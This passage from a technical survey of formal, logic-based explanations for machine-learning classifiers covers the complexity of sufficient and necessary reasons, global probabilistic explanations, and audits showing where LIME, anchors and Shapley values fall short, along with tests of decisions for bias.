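| Is it a maximal sufficient condition, by count? | in L | in Π2P | in Π2P, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
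| Is it a maximal sufficient condition, by inclusion? | in coNP | Π2P-complete | Π2P-complete |

Perceptrons are easy to analyze here, although checking a global sufficient set for a perceptron is coNP-complete. A condition specifies values or links between features, which leaves a single worst case to calculate. For example, the admissions perceptron admits an applicant when 2W + F + E + 2G − 4 ≥ 0. Under the condition "F = 1, E = 1 and W ≠ G", F and E contribute 2, and W and G contribute another 2 because exactly one of them is 1. Subtracting 4 leaves 0, so the condition guarantees admission.

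For any sufficient condition of a perceptron, there is a condition without equalities that covers just as many instances. One can therefore find the largest coverage by sorting the features by weight, much as one finds smallest sufficient reasons.

### Why sufficient conditions are harder for diagrams

A list of requirements is necessary for a class exactly when each requirement is necessary. A single member of the class that violates one requirement therefore shows that the list is not necessary. On a diagram, an algorithm can guess the violated requirement and follow a path, storing only that requirement and its current position.

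To test whether W = G is necessary for admission, the algorithm takes the positive branch at W, which turns the requirement into 1 = G. It then takes the negative branch at G, which gives 1 = 0. Positive branches at F and E lead to "admit". This path describes an admitted applicant who violates the requirement, so W = G is not necessary.

Refuting a sufficient condition means finding an instance outside the class that meets all the condition's requirements at once. If the condition requires many pairs of features to be equal, the algorithm has to store each feature's value until it reaches the feature that must match it, and the two can be far apart on the path.

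Calautti and colleagues use this to encode logical formulas, much as in the earlier argument that merging two free diagrams is hard. One diagram again checks the clauses, but the condition replaces the second diagram by requiring all copies of each variable to be equal. For the formula "x and not x", there is one feature for each occurrence of x, and the diagram outputs "yes" if the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. If the two must be equal, it can only output "no". In general, the condition guarantees "no" exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether it does is coNP-complete.

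Without equalities and inequalities between features, it is easy to check whether a condition is sufficient on the same diagram. As with trees, one pass along the branches that agree with the fixed values shows which leaves are still possible. For "F = 1 and E = 1", the negative branches at W and G lead to "reject", so the condition is not sufficient. The higher complexity therefore comes from linking features to one another, not from sufficiency itself.

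Links also make it hard to confirm that a sufficient condition is maximal. With plain values, one can weaken a condition only by dropping requirements, and if no single requirement can be dropped, no group of them can be either. Equalities allow many more ways to weaken it. In the proof for networks, the starting condition sets a feature s and n other features to 0. One can weaken it by leaving s open and, for each of the others, either keeping the value 0 or requiring the feature to equal s. This gives 2ⁿ candidates, one for each assignment of n variables in a formula. A candidate is sufficient exactly when its assignment makes the formula true whatever values the remaining variables take. Searching for a weaker sufficient condition therefore means solving a "there is a choice such that, for all completions" problem.

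Strengthening a necessary condition is straightforward by comparison. With 100 features, there are only 10,100 informative requirements to test: 200 that fix one feature and 9,900 that link two. Joining those that hold gives the strongest necessary condition. This takes polynomial time for perceptrons and diagrams, and a solver could do the tests for networks.

### Averaging over all instances

Because strict global sufficient sets are usually so large, *Unifying Formal Explanations* relaxes the definition by averaging the probability used for local explanations. The score of a set S is

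v(S) = E_x [ Pr_z ( f(z) = f(x) | z and x agree on S ) ],

where x and z are random instances. One draws an applicant, then draws a second applicant who matches the first on S, and v(S) is the probability that both get the same decision. A probabilistic global sufficient set is one whose score is at least δ.

If the classifier admits a share p of a group, two random members have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)². With uniform inputs and no features fixed, the classifier admits 3/8 of applicants, so the score is (3/8)² + (5/8)² = 0.53125. Fixing W and G splits the applicants into four groups of equal size. The classifier admits everyone with both and no one with neither, so these two groups score 1. It admits a quarter of those with exactly one, so the other two groups each score 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625. The average is 0.8125. With two classes, any set of features scores at least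 0.5, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it may sound.

The global score has two advantages over the local probability. The first is that it is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers it. For the applicant without work experience, fixing F and E gave a local probability of 3/4, and adding ¬W lowered it to 1/2. Globally, adding W to F and E raises the score from 0.625 to 0.75, because other applicants gain more than this one loses. For yes/no features and two classes, the gain within each group is 2ab(p − q)², where a and b are the shares of the group with and without the new feature, and p and q are their admission rates. This gain cannot be negative, so the score never falls, whatever the distribution.

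If the features are independent, the score is also supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one it contains. Adding G raises the score by 0.125 when nothing else is fixed, by 0.156 after W, by 0.188 after W and F, and by 0.25 after W, F and E. Supermodularity can fail when features are dependent. In the paper's example, the class equals the first of two correlated features. Adding the second feature raises the score by 0.08 when nothing else is fixed, but by nothing once the first is fixed.

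Monotonicity makes deletion reliable again, because removing features never raises the score. At δ = 0.8, the algorithm can remove E, which leaves a score of 0.875, and then F, which leaves 0.8125. Removing W or G next would lower the score to about 0.656, so the algorithm stops at {W, G}, and no smaller part of this set can reach 0.8. But the minimal set is no longer unique. At δ = 0.75, {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G} are all subset-minimal, and some classifiers have exponentially many such sets.

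For a decision tree with independent features, an algorithm can calculate the score by comparing every pair of leaves. It can therefore find a subset-minimal global set in polynomial time, but the corresponding local problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

If a dataset is used in place of the distribution, comparing every pair of its instances gives the score for any model that runs quickly, including networks and forests. The paper contrasts this with the problem for single decisions of such models, which it reports is hard even when the dataset contains one instance. The two results are not quite comparable. Under the formula above, a dataset of one instance leaves nothing to search for, since only the classes of that instance and the explained instance matter. The local problem can be hard only if the values of the two instances are combined into new inputs, which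 the global calculation does not include. The result for trees avoids this mismatch because, with independent features, the distribution already includes such combinations.

The framework covers necessary reasons too. Their global score is the average probability that the class changes when the features in S are redrawn and the rest stay fixed. It equals one minus the sufficiency score of the other features. This score is also monotone and, with independent features, it is submodular, so additional features contribute less and less. (A strict necessary reason requires only that some change can alter the class, so it corresponds to a probability above 0, not to the value δ = 1 that the paper gives.)

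For submodular scores, adding the most useful feature at each step gives a set close to the smallest. The paper proves that a necessary set found this way is larger than the smallest by at most a factor logarithmic in the dataset's size. For sufficient sets, the factor also depends on how much a feature's contribution varies with the other features in the set.

These two guarantees assume both a fixed dataset and independent features, which is very restrictive. If m yes/no features vary independently within a dataset, all 2^m combinations of their values must appear in it. A dataset of 10,000 instances can therefore have at most 13 such features, and one could test all 8,192 sets of features directly. The guarantees for deletion do not require both assumptions, so they are the more useful part of the result.

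### When the data are too sparse

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that a dataset covers only a negligible share of the possible inputs when there are many features. An explanation fitted to the dataset may then miss the classifier's logic, especially where features matter only in combination. For example, in 10,000 random records of 50 yes/no features, any 30 of the features will probably give every record a different combination of values. No two records then match on those 30 features, so the features get a perfect score whatever the classifier does.

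They therefore assume that every combination of values has a positive probability, and query the classifier on inputs they choose. They also fix the size of the explanation instead of the threshold, and look for the highest-scoring set of at most k features.

The method uses Fourier analysis. For yes/no features with uniform inputs, it codes each feature and the class as +1 or −1. Any classifier is then a weighted sum of products of features, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The score of a set is (1 + A)/2, where A is the sum of the squared weights of all products that use only features in the set. For the set {W, G} in the admissions classifier, the constant has weight −1/4, W and G have weight 1/2 each, and their product has weight 1/4. The squares add up to 0.625, so the score is 0.8125, as before. The best explanation is therefore the set with the largest A. A similar identity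 holds for non-uniform distributions and for features with more than two values, if the features are independent.

There are exponentially many weights, so the algorithm looks only for the large ones:

1. **Recovery.** It goes through the features in order and decides whether each belongs to the product. At each step it estimates the total squared weight of all products that begin with these choices, and it abandons the branch if the total is small. Only a few branches can survive, because all the squares add up to 1.
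2. **Pruning.** It discards features that contribute little to products of at most k features.
3. **Selection.** It tries every set of at most k remaining features and returns the best.

With a probability chosen in advance, the result scores within ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features and in (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, c and 1/ε, even if one can only query the classifier. The pruning step makes this possible by limiting how many features remain. For k = 3 and ε = 0.35, at most 202 remain, however many there were at the start.

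Koriche and Bounia compared this algorithm with a greedy method that adds the most useful feature at each step. One test was a trap in which a single feature reduces the error (one minus the score) by itself, while the others help only when all of them are present. The greedy method chose the single feature and usually stopped there. Its error stayed at 0.25 in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed at least three features. The spectral algorithm found the full explanation in all 40 of its runs. Such traps exist because, under supermodularity, a feature can contribute almost nothing until others are added.

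The difference was much smaller on real data. The team trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, and converted every feature to yes/no. The table shows how often each method found the best possible set on five of them, over 30 runs with k from 1 to 5:

| Dataset | Features | Best set found, spectral | Best set found, greedy | Time of one spectral run, k = 5 (s) |
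|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8 | 30 | 25 | 244 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 30 | 21 | 397 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 30 | 26 | 949 |
| Mushroom | 20 | 24 | 17 | 1,998 |
| Credit-G | 20 | 24 | 21 | 2,464 |

Across the nine datasets, the spectral algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. The spectral algorithm was also more consistent, returning the same set in every run for a given dataset and k. But the greedy method took a fraction of a second, and its worst result was within 0.018 of the optimum. The spectral algorithm's extra computation is therefore worthwhile mainly if one suspects that features matter only in combination.

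The formal guarantee provides little information about these results. The experiments used ε = 0.35, a loose tolerance given that the error of any set is at most 0.5, and about a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires. The spectral algorithm's largest gap to the optimum was only 0.004, far better than the theorem guarantees. Reducing ε quickly increases the computation needed, because the number of samples grows with 1/ε⁴. Each additional yes/no feature in the explanation also roughly quadruples the number of queries. Koriche and Bounia report that with around 60 features a run takes several hours and the guarantee becomes trivial.

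A further limitation is that the calculation treats features as independent. For COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, the best three features are being over 31, having more than two prior offences and being under 25. The calculation therefore includes people who are both over 31 and under 25. The paper lists distributions with dependent features as future work.

### Four choices behind an explanation

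*Unifying Formal Explanations* describes all these tasks as the search for a small set of features whose score reaches a threshold. Anyone requesting such an explanation makes four choices, each of which can change both the answer and how hard it is to compute. The table shows this difficulty for decision trees, varying one choice per row. Unless otherwise noted, its entries refer to strict sufficient sets for a single decision.

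| Choice | In the admissions example | Cost for a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient or necessary | For the applicant with all four qualities, keeping W and G guarantees admission, and losing W and F overturns it | Smallest sufficient reason: NP-complete. Smallest necessary reason: P |
| Local or global | W and G settle this applicant's class, but only all four features settle everyone's | Smallest local set: NP-complete. Smallest global set: P |
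| Strict or probabilistic | A global set needs four features at δ = 1, but only W and G at δ = 0.8 | Subset-minimal strict set: P. Subset-minimal probabilistic set: not in P unless P = NP |
| Subset-minimal or smallest | WFE and WG are both subset-minimal for this applicant, but only WG is smallest | Subset-minimal set: P. Smallest set: NP-complete |

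## What guaranteed explanations add to trust in a model

A sufficient reason comes with a proof that the classifier makes the same decision on every input containing that reason. Tools such as LIME, SHAP and anchors don't provide this proof, but they are usually much easier to apply to large models. Whether the proof is worth computing depends on how often these tools mislead people and on what people can do with a correct reason.

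### The argument from high-stakes decisions

The researchers who developed the logical approach argue that an explanation of a model's decision on a loan or a medical treatment must be true of the model, because people will act on it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, describe explanations as hints about how a model behaves. If the hints do not reflect the model's real properties, people cannot use them to understand it fully. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, go further and call most explanation methods in current use untrustworthy. Darwiche and Hirth also use exact reasons to answer other questions about a decision, such as whether it was biased. A method that misses some of the reasons can get these answers wrong.

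Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act establishes a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Citing this right, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that a developer must not be able to simply invent an explanation, and that there should ideally be a way to verify or contest it. A sufficient reason meets this demand well, because one input that has the feature values it lists but is classified differently is enough to refute it.

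### Auditing LIME and anchors

Exact methods can also test explanations from other tools. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class, and used LIME and anchors to explain every distinct case. For each explanation, a solver searched the whole input space for an input with the same values on the listed features but a different predicted class. If it found none, it checked whether any listed feature was unnecessary.

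| Dataset | Cases | Not sufficient, LIME | Not sufficient, anchors | Superfluous features, LIME | Superfluous features, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

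One of their examples is a very small model that classifies animals. It labels a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor for this decision is "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the original dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The anchor also mentions hair and teeth, which the model doesn't use. A correct reason is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail".

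The percentages in the table are weaker evidence against the two tools than they appear, because the audit tests for a guarantee that neither tool offers. Anchors allow exceptions by design, but the audit counts an anchor as a failure if it has a single exception anywhere in the input space. LIME assigns weights to features, with no guarantee that the top few determine the decision. The audit had to set how many features LIME returned, and used the size of an exact reason. Some of the counterexamples may also be impossible inputs, which accounted for many of the anchors' apparent errors in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

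But anchors can also miss their own, weaker target. Izza and colleagues found this in experiments on decision trees, though they measured it on uniformly random inputs. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) avoids most of this objection by filling in the missing pixels of handwritten digits with a model of what such images look like. Anchors with a target of 95 percent still fell well short of it for a classifier that tells 3s from 5s. This is stronger evidence against anchors than the table, because it tests them against their own target.

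The audit also repaired explanations that were not sufficient. The solver ran the deletion algorithm and tried to delete the original explanation's features last, to keep as many of them as possible. Checking an explanation took 1.3 seconds or less on average, and repairing one took between 0.1 and 8.3 seconds. The corrected explanations were longer. On the German credit data, anchors had 2.2 conditions on average and the corrected reasons had 9.0. On lending, where most anchors were already correct, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4.

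### Shapley values and irrelevant features

SHAP is harder to audit because it gives each feature a score instead of identifying a set of features. The scores approximate Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the value of a set of features is the model's average output when those features keep the instance's values and the others vary. A feature's Shapley value is the change in this average output when the feature is fixed, averaged over all possible orders of fixing the features one at a time.

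The applicant who lacks only the GPA has W, F and E. If all combinations of features are equally likely, the classifier admits 3/4 of the completions once W and F are fixed. Fixing the missing GPA next lowers this to 1/2, so the GPA contributes −1/4 in that order. Averaging over all 24 orders in which the features can be fixed gives 0.302 for W, 0.260 each for F and E, and −0.198 for the missing GPA. But the missing GPA is logically irrelevant to the decision, because the only sufficient reason, WFE, doesn't include it.

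Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found that an irrelevant feature can even have the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. In one of their examples, a classifier uses four yes/no features and classifies an instance as "yes". The first feature of this instance is "no". The classifier outputs "no" only if the first feature is "no" and exactly one of the other three differs from its value in the instance. Fixing those three at their values in the instance guarantees a "yes", and no guarantee is possible without all three, so the first feature is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is −0.172, while the other three have 0.120 each.

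To see how common this is, they went through all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features and all sixteen instances of each. The table shows the share of functions with at least one instance where the problem occurs:

| Problem | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
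| A relevant feature has zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

The shares are high partly because a function counts if the problem appears in any of its sixteen instances. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of the roughly one million instances, or about 10 percent. Most functions of four features are also very different from trained models. For models learned from six small datasets, however, the share of instances with a misranking ranged from 3 to 59 percent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings occur for functions with any number of variables.

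All these results concern exact Shapley values, which the SHAP tool only estimates. On the same six datasets, SHAP put the features in the same order as the exact values for 113 of 3,200 instances, or 3.5 percent. This measure is strict because it counts a swap between two nearly equal scores as an error. But for about 30 percent of the instances, SHAP had more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order.

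### Do Shapley values answer a different question?

One reply is that Shapley values and sufficient reasons measure different things. The missing GPA counts against the applicant in the sense that applicants without it are admitted less often, and the Shapley value of −0.198 correctly reflects this. The GPA is irrelevant only because no minimal set of features that guarantees the admission includes it.

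Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate this objection and answer that a feature is irrelevant exactly when no minimal change that overturns the decision includes it, so an irrelevant feature plays no part in keeping or changing the decision. But by the duality theorem, these minimal changes, taken together, contain the same features as the sufficient reasons, so the answer restates their definition of importance and adds little independent support for it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) similarly rejects the idea that the sign of a score could justify giving weight to an irrelevant feature.

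SHAP can give a relevant feature a score of zero, which is a more troubling case for its defenders. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features and a numerical output. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If it is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on whether the second feature is 0 or 1. When both features are 1, the first one alone guarantees the output. Fixing the first feature before the second raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, but fixing it after the second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. The two changes cancel, so the first feature gets a score of 0, while the second gets 1/4. Someone who read the scores as a ranking of what matters would wrongly conclude that the second feature matters more, even though each score is a correct average.

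The critics' early examples treated class labels as numbers, which is artificial because renumbering the classes changes the scores. Létoffé and colleagues have since given examples with real-valued features and continuous outputs, so the problem does not depend on numbered classes or sudden jumps.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé attribute the problem with Shapley values to the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each set of features. They keep Shapley values but propose a value function that is 1 if the set is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. For the applicant who lacks only the GPA, W, F and E then score 1/3 each and the GPA scores 0. For the applicant with all four qualities, W and G score 1/3 each and F and E score 1/6 each. This is more informative than counting how many sufficient reasons contain each feature, which gives all four the same score. However,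 the new scores no longer show that the missing GPA counted against the first applicant.

The new scores are also hard to compute. The developers' tool, nuSHAP, samples random orders of the features and checks sufficiency only against a set of sample inputs, because checking against the model itself would take too long. This loses some of the rigour that motivated the scores, because the results, as the developers acknowledge, are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model.

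*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another dispute about the value function, over whether the free features should vary independently of the fixed ones or as they would in real data. Independent variation suits debugging, but it can test the model on unrealistic inputs. Both versions give the same results when the features are independent, as they are in the admissions and four-feature examples, so neither version fixes those cases. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, proposes other measures based on the Shapley value as possible remedies.

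The dispute remains open as of 2026. Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. They quote a defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals, and they reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. That is fair, but their own case depends on calling a score "misleading" whenever it disagrees with logical relevance, and whether such a score is misleading is the point in dispute.

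Their experiments have the same limitation. They compared the top five features according to SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. Although they report "essentially no correlation", the average similarity was 0.84 for iris flowers (which have only four features), about 0.7 for another small dataset, and 0 for MNIST images. The two scores often differ, but the experiments don't show which one serves a user better.

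Some criticism of SHAP does not rely on sufficient reasons. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it makes the set of models that could have produced it less complex, in a precise statistical sense. By this standard, neither SHAP values nor anchors are informative about decision trees in general, though both are if the tree is known to be shallow. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that common readings of SHAP values hold only for stable or additive models. In its example, people of almost the same age have age scores with opposite signs. Given this and the zero-score example, it is unsafe to read a single SHAP value as the role a feature played in a decision, whichever side is right about relevance.

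### Testing a decision for bias

Darwiche and Hirth use sufficient reasons to test whether a decision depends on protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, which should not affect it. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected feature.

If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, it still guarantees the decision after any change to the protected features, so the decision is unbiased. If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the unprotected features alone cannot guarantee the decision. Some change to the protected features must then alter it, so the decision is biased.

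Suppose F, whether someone is applying for the first time, is protected in the admissions example:

| Applicant has | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, F, E, G | admit | WG, WFE, FEG | no |
| W, F, E | admit | WFE | yes |
| W, E | reject | ¬F¬G | yes |
| W, F | reject | ¬E¬G | no |

The second and third applicants differ only in F and get opposite decisions. Four of the sixteen possible applicants get a biased decision.

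A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth proved that a single sufficient reason with a protected feature is enough to show that a classifier is biased, even if the decision it explains is unbiased. The first applicant's admission is unbiased because WG is a sufficient reason for it, but WFE is also a sufficient reason. Since WFE is minimal, W and E alone do not guarantee admission, so F must make a difference for some applicant with W and E. An auditor could therefore detect the classifier's bias by examining the reasons for this unbiased decision.

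With one yes/no protected feature, flipping it and running the model again is easier than using the theorem, which is more useful when there are several. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a classifier admits applicants with a good GPA who also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has a good GPA, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. His two sufficient reasons are "good GPA and male" and "good GPA and rich hometown". Changing his gender or his hometown alone leaves him admitted, but changing both does not, so the decision is biased. With twenty protected features, there would be about a million combinations to try. If the complete reason is given as a circuit, we can set the protected literals to false and the others to true, and evaluate the circuit once. The decision is biased exactly when the result is false.

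The test requires all the reasons, and a formula that fully describes the classifier may omit some. Darwiche and Hirth mention the function XZ ∨ Y¬Z, which has a third prime implicant, XY, that the formula does not need. If all three features are positive and Z is protected, the decision looks biased from XZ alone, but it is unbiased because XY is also a reason and does not include Z.

A decision that is unbiased in this sense can still be part of an unequal pattern, because other features can be correlated with the protected one. Suppose the university switched to a classifier that admits exactly the applicants with W and G. No decision would depend on F, so all would pass the test. But in the original naive Bayes model, first-time applicants are much more likely to have W and G, so the new classifier would admit 56 percent of them and only 14 percent of the others. The test does not determine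 whether that is unfair, which depends on the university's goals and the applicants.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The same gap between the model and the world affects every sufficient reason. WFE guarantees admission for the applicant who lacks only the GPA, but by the model's own estimate, 44 percent of such applicants belong in the "reject" class, and the model's estimates may be wrong too. A badly trained classifier's sufficient reasons are just as rigorous as an accurate one's. Sufficient reasons can help a person notice that the model relies on something absurd, but only if that person already knows enough about the subject to recognize it.

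The guarantee is also limited to the model as encoded for the solver. For boosted trees, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva encoded the sums of tree outputs with exact fractions, whereas deployed software usually rounds its numbers. When two classes are almost tied, rounding could change the result. The guarantee also does not cover possible errors in the steps before the model, such as converting a person's records into features.

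A strict guarantee prevents false reasons, but a correct reason can still mislead if someone else chooses it. A university that wanted to hide its use of F could cite WG to explain why it admitted the applicant with all four qualities, which is true and reveals nothing about F. Someone who saw only WFE might wrongly conclude that this admission depended on applying for the first time. In a larger model, one decision can have billions of sufficient reasons to choose from. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which providers could manipulate other kinds of explanation. Publishing the complete reason would solve this problem for small models, and for larger ones an auditor could at least choose the order in which the algorithm tries to drop features.

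In some domains, individual features mean little to people. A list of several hundred pixels may be provably sufficient and minimal, yet give no idea of what shape or object the network responded to. Shorter reasons would help only partly, because each item would still be a single pixel.

### Whether people understand models better

There is some evidence that explanations stating what is enough for a decision, or what would change it, help people predict a model's behaviour better than additive scores do. *Unifying Formal Explanations* attributes this finding to three studies, including the user study in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2018 paper on anchors. It also lists work that used such explanations to detect bias and debug models.

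The anchors study supports the form of sufficient reasons more than their guarantee. Anchors are also short lists of conditions, but they allow exceptions, often more than intended. The participants therefore benefited from explanations most of which would fail a strict audit. Exact reasons might help more, because they never lead a person to mispredict the model's output in a case they cover, or less, because they are longer and cover fewer cases. On the german credit data, a person would have to keep track of nine conditions instead of two. The study cannot show which effect is larger, and predicting a model's output is a different skill from judging when the output is wrong.

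### Checking the explanation software

A guarantee is only as reliable as the program that computes it. For example, Huang and Marques-Silva note in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that other researchers had found an earlier algorithm for exact Shapley values to be unsound.

One safeguard is to have the program produce a certificate that a simpler, separate program can check. To certify that the sufficient reason WG is minimal, the program can give one rejected applicant with W but not G and one with G but not W, and anyone can confirm these by running the classifier. Certifying that WG is sufficient is harder, because it requires showing that no counterexample exists. A solver can support this claim by recording each step of its reasoning, but the record may be very long for a large network.

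*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool that gives checkable results for a related task, estimating how many of a network's inputs satisfy a given condition. Binarized networks restrict their weights and unit outputs to two values, so solvers can treat them as logical constraints. The tool adds random constraints that each remove about half of the remaining solutions, counts the few left, and doubles the count once for each added constraint. A separate checker then verifies the certificate for the result.

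The tool could check probabilistic explanations, though it does not produce explanations itself. For uniformly random inputs, a set of features preserves a decision with 95 percent probability if 95 percent of the ways to fill in the remaining features keep the class, and the tool estimates counts of this kind. The encoding of the network would still need to be verified separately, even if the count were checked.
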